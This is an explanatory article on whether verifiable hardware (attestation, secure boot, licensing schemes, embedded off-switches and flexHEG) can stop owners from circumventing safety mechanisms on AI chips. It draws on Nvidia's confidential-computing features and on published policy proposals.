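# Can Verifiable Hardware Stop People from Circumventing Safety Mechanisms on AI Chips?

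## What on-chip safety mechanisms are and who would try to defeat them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100. Companies link a great many of these chips together to train the most capable models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions systems of more than 100,000 H100s. It also explains why governments have taken an interest in the hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world, but chips are physical objects that very few companies manufacture. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules about them could leave almost all other computing alone.

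An on-chip safety mechanism is a function in an AI chip, its firmware or the module that carries it, that reports on what the chip does or limits what it can do. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presented the idea to US policymakers as a way to enforce export controls and, later, international agreements on AI. Congress is now considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some way to determine where advanced AI chips are. The chip industry's US association has called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately said the company could meet the rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

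### What the mechanisms would do

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow the area down. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may have been busy. O’Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then assume the worst about the chip's location.

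A mechanism that counts operations would read counters inside the chip, such as a clock-cycle counter, and issue a signed total. A regulator could compare that total with a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.

Under a licensing scheme, a regulator or manufacturer issues a signed file that entitles one particular chip to a set amount of work. The chip counts down as it computes, and when the allowance runs out it slows down or stops until a new licence arrives. Another mechanism limits cluster size by restricting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires very fast links among thousands of chips, so each chip would check the identity of the others before exchanging data and would accept only a fixed number of partners.

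These mechanisms are at different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 of them for technical readiness. It classifies software location checks as near-term, on-chip meters and hardware-enforced licences as still needing research and development, and networking limits inside the chip as speculative.

### Firmware, keys and the root of trust

All of these functions depend on the chip running the right software and storing a secret securely. Firmware is the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its basic functions. Manufacturers need to be able to update it, but this creates a risk that an owner could load their own firmware and switch the counter off.

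Digital signatures guard against this. The signer holds a private key, a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, but anyone with the public key can check it. Changing a single character of the file makes the check fail. In secure boot, the manufacturer signs each version of the firmware. When the power comes on, a short program that nobody can alter after manufacture runs first. It checks the signature on the next piece of software and starts that software only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way until the chip is fully running.

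Unlike secure boot, attestation lets a distant regulator check which firmware a chip has loaded. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the firmware, adds a random number that the other side has just sent (so that nobody can replay an old answer), and signs both with its own private key. In the terms of the RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a reference document on attestation for internet engineers, the chip is the "attester" and its statement is "evidence". A "verifier" appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" decides whether to trust the device. In a scheme for AI chips, one regulator might well do both of these jobs.

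The unalterable first program and the secret keys make up the root of trust. The US standards institute NIST, in one version of its glossary entry *roots of trust*, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted", meaning that nothing underneath checks it. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner who managed to read out a chip's private key could defeat a location check. The owner could load the key onto a second chip in a permitted country, which would answer the location server with valid signatures, and ship the original anywhere.

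### When the owner is the attacker

These techniques are already in common use. CNAS points out that the iPhone uses on-chip security to keep unauthorised applications off, that Google uses it to check remotely on the chips in its data centres, and that many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Google's case is easier because the hardware's owner wants the protection to work, keeps the machines behind locked doors, and would be harmed by a break-in. O'Gara and colleagues note that most work on chip security has likewise aimed to protect the user's secrets.

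With an on-chip safety mechanism, the owner is the one with a motive to break the protection. The owner also has the chip and may be able to work on it in a laboratory for as long as it takes. According to CNAS, commercial versions of the technology are typically not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CNAS uses the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, whether a hostile state or an ordinary company avoiding a reporting rule.

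Manufacturers have been in this position before. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, recounts how pay-TV companies fought pirates who cloned their subscriber cards, and how printer makers fought rival suppliers of cartridges. It reports that many secure devices on the market are insecure, but that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack. This is encouraging, but unlike a chip owner trying to defeat a safety mechanism, a bank wants its security module to stay secure and would not normally ask a laboratory to extract the keys.

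### Evident, resistant, responsive

Three words used to describe these defences are easy to confuse. To tell them apart, it helps to imagine an attacker who wants a secret key kept inside a small metal box.

A numbered seal across the lid makes the box tamper-evident. An attacker can still open the box, but an inspector can later see that someone did. Couriers once carried paper cipher keys in "tattle-tale containers" for this reason. The seal does not help if no one inspects it, or if the attacker does not mind being discovered.

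Filling the box with hard, opaque epoxy makes it tamper-resistant, which O'Gara and colleagues define as making tampering too expensive for some relevant attackers but not all. How much the epoxy adds to the cost depends on how hard it is to remove in practice. *Tamper Resistance* reports that a patient attacker can scrape it off a circuit with a knife, although in theory this should wreck the components.

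A switch under the lid that cuts power to the key's memory makes the box tamper-responsive, because opening the lid erases the key. Early bank modules worked this way, but they had two drawbacks. An attacker could avoid the switch by cutting through the casing, and maintenance crews erased the keys whenever they changed the batteries.

O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the skill and money to defeat. A box that is tamper-proof against a start-up company may therefore be only tamper-resistant against an intelligence service. CNAS puts tamper evidence first, arguing that it could be enough wherever inspectors can visit from time to time, and treats full tamper-proofing as a goal for later generations of chips.

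### Who the attackers are

How much security a chip needs depends on who is attacking and what they stand to lose. CNAS distinguishes three contexts. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very heavily and don't care whether they are discovered. For hardware, the most important distinction is between covert and overt attackers.

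The usefulness of tamper-evident hardware depends as much on the penalties for cheating as on the engineering. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, borrows a model of covert cheating from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a secret training run is worth $100 million to a company and that exposure would cost it $500 million. Any chance of detection above 20% then makes the expected loss larger than the gain, and a seal plus a decent inspection programme may be enough. If exposure would cost only $80 million, even certain detection does not deter the company, which is in practice an overt attacker, and only a defence that stops the attack helps.

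Ansari sorts attackers by their means:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack the logic of a mechanism, by altering firmware where secure boot is weak, disguising their workloads or exploiting mistakes in the way a chip checks licences. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with this.
- **Well-resourced non-state actors** in permissive jurisdictions can add physical attacks on selected chips, such as inferring a key from a chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage at the moment it checks a licence.
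- **States** have access to semiconductor laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit individual circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for them, to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. The greater danger in this tier is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which would spread through an entire production run.

Ansari concludes from this that tamper resistance can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating more expensive than complying for companies and non-state groups, and leaves traces that inspectors can find when a state attacks its own chips.

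That seems a sensible target, with two reservations. First, an attacker's budget doesn't determine whether it needs to hide. A state that has signed a treaty and wants to keep its reputation is a covert attacker with an enormous budget, and it becomes an overt one if it leaves the treaty. A smuggling ring beyond the reach of any court may be overt on a modest budget. Evidence of tampering left on a chip deters neither the smugglers nor a state that has left the treaty. Second, attackers in a lower tier can probably get some of the capabilities of a higher one. IBM proposed a similar ranking in 1991, running from "clever outsiders" through "knowledgeable insiders" to "funded organizations", and *Tamper Resistance* calls it a bit dated because the outsiders now rent the organisations' equipment. O'Gara and colleagues also observe that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which are used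 to image and alter finished chips, are getting cheaper.

### Attacks that spread

Ansari's argument about states depends on the claim that physical attacks do not scale, which needs some care. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, compares two kinds of lock. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and the picker has to start again with each lock. With electronic hotel locks, one person can find a design flaw, make a card that opens every door and publish the method, so that people with no skill can do the same. Schneier calls this a class break, meaning an attack that defeats every system of a type at once.

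As an invented example, suppose a laboratory can disable the mechanism in one AI chip for $20,000, including the cost of the chips it ruins along the way. Disabling it in ten thousand chips would cost $200 million. Now suppose a team instead spends $5 million finding a firmware flaw that lets it unlock each chip for $50. Unlocking ten thousand chips would then cost $5.5 million, or $550 each. The laboratory attack is cheaper for up to about 250 chips, after which the class break is cheaper by a growing margin. Extra protection also affects the two attacks differently. Doubling the laboratory's work adds $20,000 per chip, while doubling the search for a flaw adds $500 per chip when spread over ten thousand chips.

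Extracting a key unique to one chip compromises only that chip. If the manufacturer has put the same secret into every chip, a single slow and expensive laboratory attack can compromise them all, which is called a class break. Sometimes an attacker needs only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could train one model across several clusters, each within the legal size limit, if a small number of compromised devices passed results between them. In that case, a high cost of compromising each chip offers much less protection than it appears to.

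Designers can try to keep attacks from spreading. Petrie (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security circuits on each chip, so an attacker would have to defeat every one without damaging the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs, and note that AI chips stay in use for only around three years, which limits how long any one break stays useful. CNAS wants a security module that blocks the chip until the owner installs the latest firmware. This would help against flaws that an update can fix, unless they are in the module itself.

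### What the evidence has to answer

The question of whether verifiable hardware can stop circumvention is really three questions, and different evidence bears on each.

The evidence on whether hardware can prevent circumvention includes chip designs, which show what engineers intend, but also laboratory attacks and the track record of locks on consumer products, which show what determined owners manage to do. The answer may depend on whether the attacker is a company or a state, and whether they need to defeat the mechanism on ten chips or ten thousand.

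If the hardware cannot prevent circumvention, will someone detect it in time? Finding a broken seal after a year is little help if the forbidden training run took three months. Nuclear inspectors' experience is relevant here, as is the practical difficulty of checking large numbers of seals, chips and locations.

Improving on-chip safety mechanisms does nothing to control the computing power of chips that lack them. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build adequately secured mechanisms, and Ansari cites a further four years before enough of the new chips would be in use. Meanwhile, manufacturers continue to sell chips without these mechanisms.

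## The security hardware already in AI chips

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already contain secure boot, secret keys and attestation. Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, not to enforce rules on the owner. Confidential computing is aimed at customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want that company to read their data. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine can then usually copy it. Confidential computing addresses this problem with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator.

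Intel and AMD offered TEEs in their server CPUs before Nvidia offered one in a GPU. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which works like a separate computer, under a control program called a hypervisor. The CPU can encrypt one virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. In 2023 Nvidia extended this protection to its Hopper-generation H100 GPU. The GPU still depends on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who breaks into that virtual machine has in effect broken the GPU's protection too.

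### Starting a protected session

Nvidia publishes overviews of its system but leaves out many details. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

The operator starts a session by switching on confidential mode. According to Nvidia's 2023 white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, the hypervisor can turn the mode on or off for each GPU, and the change takes effect when the GPU resets. The firmware wipes the GPU's memory during the reset, so nobody can read what the previous user left there.

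Secure boot then starts several small control processors in sequence, each of which runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. Some boards have a separate security chip, made by Microchip, which starts before the GPU. That chip and the permanent first program inside the GPU both check the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor. This processor then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which is the GPU's main controller. A processor called SEC2 starts last. Some of the firmware comes with Nvidia's driver, the software a computer uses to control the GPU, and is stored in unprotected memory until the GPU loads it. An operator could alter it there, but the signature check would fail.

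A firewall now blocks the host computer from most of the GPU's memory and most of its registers, the numbered slots that a computer normally uses to read and change the GPU's settings. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million register positions. With the mode off, 7.94% returned a value. With it on, only 1,042 did, or about 0.02%, and nearly all the others returned zero.

Next, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret number through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each side sends the other a public message and computes the number from what it receives, but an eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot compute it. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.

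They need these keys because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory. To send data, the driver encrypts it and leaves it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it behind the firewall, and results come back the same way. The operator can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data. The encryption also reveals any alteration, and a running count of messages prevents an attacker from resending a recorded message.

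### The attestation report

Before trusting the GPU, the tenant needs to know that it is a real Nvidia chip running the right firmware. Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100 at the factory and, according to its white paper, destroys all other copies. Each time it starts, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which signs the GPU's attestation reports. Nvidia has signed a certificate for the fused key, and the fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so anyone with Nvidia's root certificate can trace a report back to Nvidia.

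The tenant's software requests a report by sending a random number of at least 128 bits. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 records, which hold fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The software compares these with the correct values, which Nvidia publishes for each version of its driver and firmware. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Nvidia runs a remote service that can do these checks for the tenant. A machine with no internet connection can do them locally, but its list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

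Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a later Nvidia white paper, explain that the driver and the GPU agree on session keys before attestation succeeds, but programs can run on the GPU only afterward. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, instead say that the GPU releases its session keys only after the certificates and report have passed. In either case, the tenant can withhold its own secrets until the check is complete. For example, a company might encrypt its stored model and send the decryption key only to a machine that has passed.

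### What outside researchers could establish

Gu and colleagues found six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the routes they could observe, the main contents were encrypted or signed, but some of the surrounding information was not. For example, commands to the GPU's main controller have encrypted contents but readable headers. An attacker who controls the host could change the pointers that mark the next command, and so repeat, reorder or skip commands. SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so an attacker could also tamper with the unprotected signals it sends when it finishes wiping memory. These weaknesses reveal something about a tenant's activity and allow some interference with it, but they fall far short of letting an attacker read the tenant's model. The researchers reported them all to Nvidia.

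Gu and colleagues learned much less about the most important route into the GPU, which carries a tenant's data, model weights and programs through Nvidia's CUDA software. The main parts of CUDA are closed-source, so they could see which keys it requested but had to infer how it used them. They also could not determine what the 1,042 readable registers do, or how SEC2 takes over during start-up. It is also uncertain which processor produces the attestation report. According to an Nvidia talk it is the Foundation Security Processor, but according to Nvidia's patents it is SEC2.

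The study is good evidence of how the H100's protection works, but weaker evidence of how well it would withstand attacks by the chip's owner, because the researchers observed a single GPU through its interfaces and did not try to extract its keys or break its firmware.

### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

Large models need many GPUs, and Nvidia's chip generations differ most in how they protect the traffic between GPUs. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection. The 2023 white paper described encrypted NVLink transfers on the H100. *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability* explained that Nvidia had removed this encryption to improve performance before releasing a confidential mode for servers with eight H100 or H200 chips. The link to the CPU is still encrypted in this mode, but someone who can tap NVLink or its switches may be able to read or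 alter what the GPUs send each other.

The next generation, Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts NVLink as well, for up to eight GPUs assigned to one virtual machine. Software support came later. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes from August 2025 listed a single-GPU mode for the B200 and an eight-GPU mode only for Hopper. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running eight B200s with encrypted NVLink.

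Blackwell's hardware can also work without the bounce buffer. The CPU and GPU would encrypt the link between them directly, and the GPU could then read the virtual machine's protected memory. This requires a compatible CPU and new drivers. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used bounce buffers for both generations, and that Linux gained first support for the new method in February 2026.

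Nvidia presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, at the CES trade show in 2026. VentureBeat and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* both report that the rack encrypts every connection among these chips, including all of NVLink. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production. These accounts describe a product launch, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements on Hopper and Blackwell. Even if the rack works as described, its encryption does not cover the network between racks, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 of them.

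Other chipmakers have documented less about their security hardware. AMD supplies one of the CPU TEEs that Nvidia's system relies on. VentureBeat says AMD's own AI rack, Helios, differs from Nvidia's in emphasizing open standards for connecting chips, but it gives no details of Helios's security. Gu and colleagues cite research on confidential computing for other accelerators, including the IPU, made by the British company Graphcore.

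### What the protection costs

Several groups have run the same workloads with confidential mode on and off. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of H100s at ETH Zurich. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured B200s. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) gives figures for the B300.

| Chip and task | Cost of the confidential mode |
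|---|---|
| H100, running language models | 4–8% of throughput |
| One B200, running a model on standard software | 34–39% of throughput |
| One B200, running a model on patched software | under 1% of throughput in most tests |
| Eight B200s, running a large model | about 3% of throughput |
| Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% |
| B300, running a large model | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a B200 one piece of work took about 15.7 microseconds with the mode on and 3.5 with it off. Software that sends many small pieces therefore slows down badly, which is why patches make so much difference. Encrypting NVLink also reduces its bandwidth by 10–18%. Patches cannot remove this loss, which matters most in training, where the GPUs constantly exchange results.

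The training figure covers eight GPUs in one server, and the overhead may well be higher for a large cluster. With the mode on, network cards can't read GPU memory directly, so data moving between servers has to pass through both servers' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid describe this problem but don't measure it.

An on-chip safety mechanism might avoid most of this overhead. Secure boot happens when the chip starts, and Nvidia says attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up that doesn't slow later requests. A mechanism that only had to report the chip's identity and firmware would not need to encrypt every transfer.

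### Which attacks Nvidia excludes

Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of attack that the confidential mode is meant to withstand:

- software attacks
- basic physical attacks
- software rollback attacks, in which someone loads an older version with known flaws
- cryptographic attacks
- data rollback and replay attacks

They place two kinds out of scope: "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service.

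Nvidia uses "basic physical attacks" to mean attacks with interposers, devices inserted into a connection to record the data passing through it. In the white paper, Nvidia says it aims to prevent interposers from leaking data or code from connections such as PCIe, which links the CPU and GPU, and DDR, the computer's main memory. Protecting main memory depends on the CPU maker's encryption, which a laboratory attack called TEE.fail later bypassed.

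Gu and colleagues describe a sophisticated physical attack in which someone removes the chip's packaging to probe the connections inside, or the memory beside the processor inside the package. Nvidia doesn't encrypt that memory on the H100 because it considers the memory safe from common tools such as interposers, so someone who tapped it could read a tenant's data directly. Gu and colleagues consider this attack technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

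Denial of service is anything the operator does to stop the work, such as cutting the power or the network. No software can prevent that. Nvidia says the operator still learns nothing, because the hypervisor cannot reach the keys and the keys disappear when the GPU resets.

### Protecting a tenant and binding an operator

Confidential computing protects a tenant from an operator, but a safety mechanism has to work when the tenant and the operator are the same party. A developer or state that trains models on its own GPUs runs both the hypervisor and the virtual machine, so it has no need to protect its data from itself.

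Such an owner can turn the confidential mode off. A tenant would notice, because attestation would fail, and could refuse to send its data. But the owner loses nothing, because the GPU still works normally without the firewall or the encryption. The check before work begins has the same limitation. Gu and colleagues explain that once the report has passed, the user of the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready, so if the owner is also the user, no outsider takes part in that decision.

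The encrypted link and the memory firewall do not restrain this owner either, because its own virtual machine holds the session keys. These protections could also make oversight harder. In the full confidential mode, Nvidia disables the GPU's performance counters, since an operator could use them to infer what a tenant is doing, and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health. An inspector working from the host would therefore see less than on an ordinary GPU. A mechanism that counts operations would need counters that keep running inside the protected area and that the firmware can report. However, the same isolation could help an inspector whom the developer does not trust with its model, since in principle the inspector's software could examine the model inside a TEE and release only the result.

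Secure boot is more directly useful because it already restricts the owner. The GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, so Nvidia could add an operation counter or a licence check to that firmware. To bypass either one, the owner would need to find a flaw in the firmware or the boot process, or attack the chip physically.

The fused key and the attestation chain could also serve both purposes. A regulator could request a signed report just as a tenant does, and a location check could use the same kind of exchange. But the GPU's report covers only the chip's identity, firmware and settings, so a regulator couldn't tell from it whether the chip is training a forbidden model. The CPU's report adds a fingerprint of the software loaded when the virtual machine started, which helps only if the regulator knows what that software can do. If a chip's key leaked, Nvidia could revoke the chip's certificate,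 but this would only warn people who check the certificate, and the chip would keep running.

Attestation also cannot force an owner to pass a regulator's request on to the chip. A tenant whose request goes unanswered can keep its data and find another provider, but a regulator learns only that something may be wrong, while the GPU may still be running. Ignoring a request has consequences only if the law penalises it or the chip stops working without fresh permission. Nvidia's confidential mode does not make the chip stop, and a mechanism that did would have to work even when the mode is off.

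Excluding sophisticated physical attacks matters much more here than in the cloud, where a company that opened the GPUs its customers rent would risk its business. A state that owns thousands of GPUs can sacrifice some of them in a laboratory, and one extracted key would let it sign false reports until Nvidia found out and revoked the certificate.

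## Proposed designs that would make a chip refuse forbidden work

Because attestation alone cannot stop a chip, several researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their permission is regularly renewed. If the owner blocks the renewals, the chip stops when its permission expires. An "off" signal sent over the internet would be simpler, but the owner could keep the chip running by blocking it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider expiring permission the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

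The idea comes from two January 2024 reports, one by CNAS and one by the research organisation RAND. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, a GPU whose licence had run out would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Later designs differ mainly in where the check takes place, which could be in the chip's existing firmware, in thousands of small circuits across the chip, or in a separate processor that controls what goes in and out.

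### Offline licensing in firmware

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) looked for the simplest licensing scheme that could run on chips already sold. Each signed licence would contain a serial number, the chip's identity and an allowance of clock cycles. The owner could load the licence by any route, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

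After secure boot, the firmware checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher serial number than any used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the serial number in protected memory and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles per second.

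Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. The count doesn't show whether a chip is doing a forbidden training run or forecasting the weather, so the regulator has to decide which owners to trust, and the chip enforces that decision.

An owner who could rewrite the protected memory might restore an earlier state and use the same licence again. To prevent this, Petrie suggests recording licences in fuses that can change only once, like those that stop a chip from loading old firmware. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If it had 100, and each licence used one, it could accept a new licence only about every 18 days over a five-year life. The longer each licence lasts, the longer an owner can keep using the chip after the regulator refuses to renew it.

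For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a version that uses one-time numbers. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number and puts it in a request. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, who signs it, and the chip accepts the signed request as permission for a set number of operations. Each signature is valid for only one request, so the chip doesn't need to remember old licences. However, the owner has to contact the regulator every time the chip restarts.

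One way to attack this design is to tamper with the wiring so that the meter undercounts, but an owner would have to repeat the work on every chip. Petrie proposes making this harder by comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their readings differ.

A firmware flaw is more dangerous because it could be a class break, a single flaw that defeats the scheme on many chips. If the manufacturer ever signs a flawed version, the owner of any chip that can still load it can exploit the flaw indefinitely. The manufacturer can publish a fix, but an owner who wants to escape the scheme won't install it. The same problem arises when the scheme is introduced, because chips already sold run firmware with no licence check. Petrie suggests a legal duty to update, or making the update a condition of the warranty and of future purchases. These measures would influence a company that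 wants to keep buying chips, but probably not a smuggler.

Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat a firmware-only scheme, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. There is also little evidence that existing chips could support the scheme. Petrie relies on an Nvidia product brief for the H100, which lists secure boot and protection against reverting to old firmware but not the amount of free protected memory.

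### Hoarded licences and stolen keys

Owners could also stockpile licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator grant a chip more licences only after receiving signed evidence that the chip has used its old ones.

One-time numbers make it harder to stockpile the files, but unused allowance can still build up inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that if a chip counts cycles, its operator can secretly leave it idle to save them. Suppose a regulator issues enough licences for continuous use, and an operator runs its chips only half the time for a year. When the licences stop, the operator has six months of full-speed computing left. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports. A secure clock inside the chip would also help, because permission could then expire on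 a fixed date whether or not the chip was used.

A thief who stole the regulator's private key could do much more damage, making valid licences for every chip without touching any hardware. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is just as valuable, since whoever holds it can sign firmware that has no licence check. An employee with access to the key could do the same without stealing it. Petrie proposes that several regulators sign each licence, or that chips require signatures from, say, two-thirds of an approved group, so that a thief would need several keys. This protection depends on how carefully the organisations guard their keys, and better chips would not make up for carelessness.

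### Thousands of small off-switches

The firmware scheme depends on a single check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and allowance. It performs a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as doing some of the additions or sending packets of data left or right, and stops when its allowance runs out. A fault in one part of the chip spoils the whole computation, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks.

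When the chip starts, every allowance is zero. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends these numbers to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs each number, and each block checks the signature on its number against a public key built into the chip's wiring. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵, so recording old licences to reuse them does not help an attacker. Altering the messages in transit does not help either, because the licence then fails the check.

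The blocks take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The messages are small too, although Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes per chip seems low for a design of this size, because 10,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. Operators of data centres with no outside connection may still object to letting any data out.

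Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's power consumption. In smartcards and payment terminals, this protection requires space, power and design effort. The blocks would also need to detect glitches, brief voltage disturbances that can make a check give the wrong result.

The side-channel part of this objection is weak against Petrie's main design. Each block stores only a public key, so measuring its power consumption would not reveal a secret that could produce licences. Glitches are a more serious threat. An attacker could try to use them to make a block accept an invalid licence, or to make its random number generator repeat a number that already has one. Petrie replies that glitches are unreliable and would have to work on thousands of separate circuits, which could make their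 checks at random times. Designers could also add protection to the blocks, since 10,000 of them would use only 2.5% of the H100's transistors even if each became five times as large. Larger blocks might be harder to fit among the chip's other circuits, and Petrie accepts that even small ones could complicate the layout.

All 10,000 copies of a circuit share any mistake in its design, so if one block wrongly accepts a malformed licence, every block of that type in every chip will too. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs. One replaces the random number with a counter, which would need about 2,000 one-time fuses to accept daily licences for five years. Another shares a secret key with the authority, in case quantum computers make public-key signatures unsafe. Ansari's doubt about side-channel protection applies fully to this version, because the block holds a secret worth stealing.

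Another version uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in a block and gives the authority a copy. For each licence, the block chooses 50 positions at random and the authority must supply the bits stored there. After 100 licences, an owner who has recorded them all has seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. The owner would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which would take around 2²⁵, or 34 million, attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

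A stolen signing key would still unlock every chip that accepts it. It would be harder to replace than in the firmware scheme, because the matching public key is built into the chip's wiring and nobody can change it after manufacture. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. If the authority lost its key, no chip could get a new licence. Backups guard against this, but each one is another copy that someone could steal.

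Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The design is mainly meant to resist a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion to spend, and resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious aim. The design offers less reassurance against someone who needs only a few chips. Petrie also concedes that faulty blocks could stop legitimate work, and that outsiders could trust the blocks only after a detailed investigation of how they were designed and made.

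### A processor that checks the work

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is meant to enforce rules about the work a chip does, such as a limit on how many operations go into training a model. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it in 2025. An early memo, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), expressed the hope that checks on the chip could remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. The later reports are less optimistic. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want registries of chips and data centres, supervision of chip production, and intelligence agencies looking for violations.

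In this design, the accelerator sits in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, and its design would be public so that rival states could examine it. In the strongest version, it acts as an "interlock", so all data and instructions must pass through it to reach the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne think that the best place for outside developers to build the interlock is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Some data-centre companies already fit their own cards, and modern cards can encrypt traffic. But a network card can check only the data that passes through it. To check work inside the server, it would have to read the accelerator's memory over a connection that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake. Building the interlock into the accelerator would be more secure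 but would need the manufacturer's help.

The developer's software would declare each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers and storing the result, so that the guarantee processor could check it. The processor would redo a random sample of the calculations and compare its answers with the originals. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which does about 0.5% of the chip's work.

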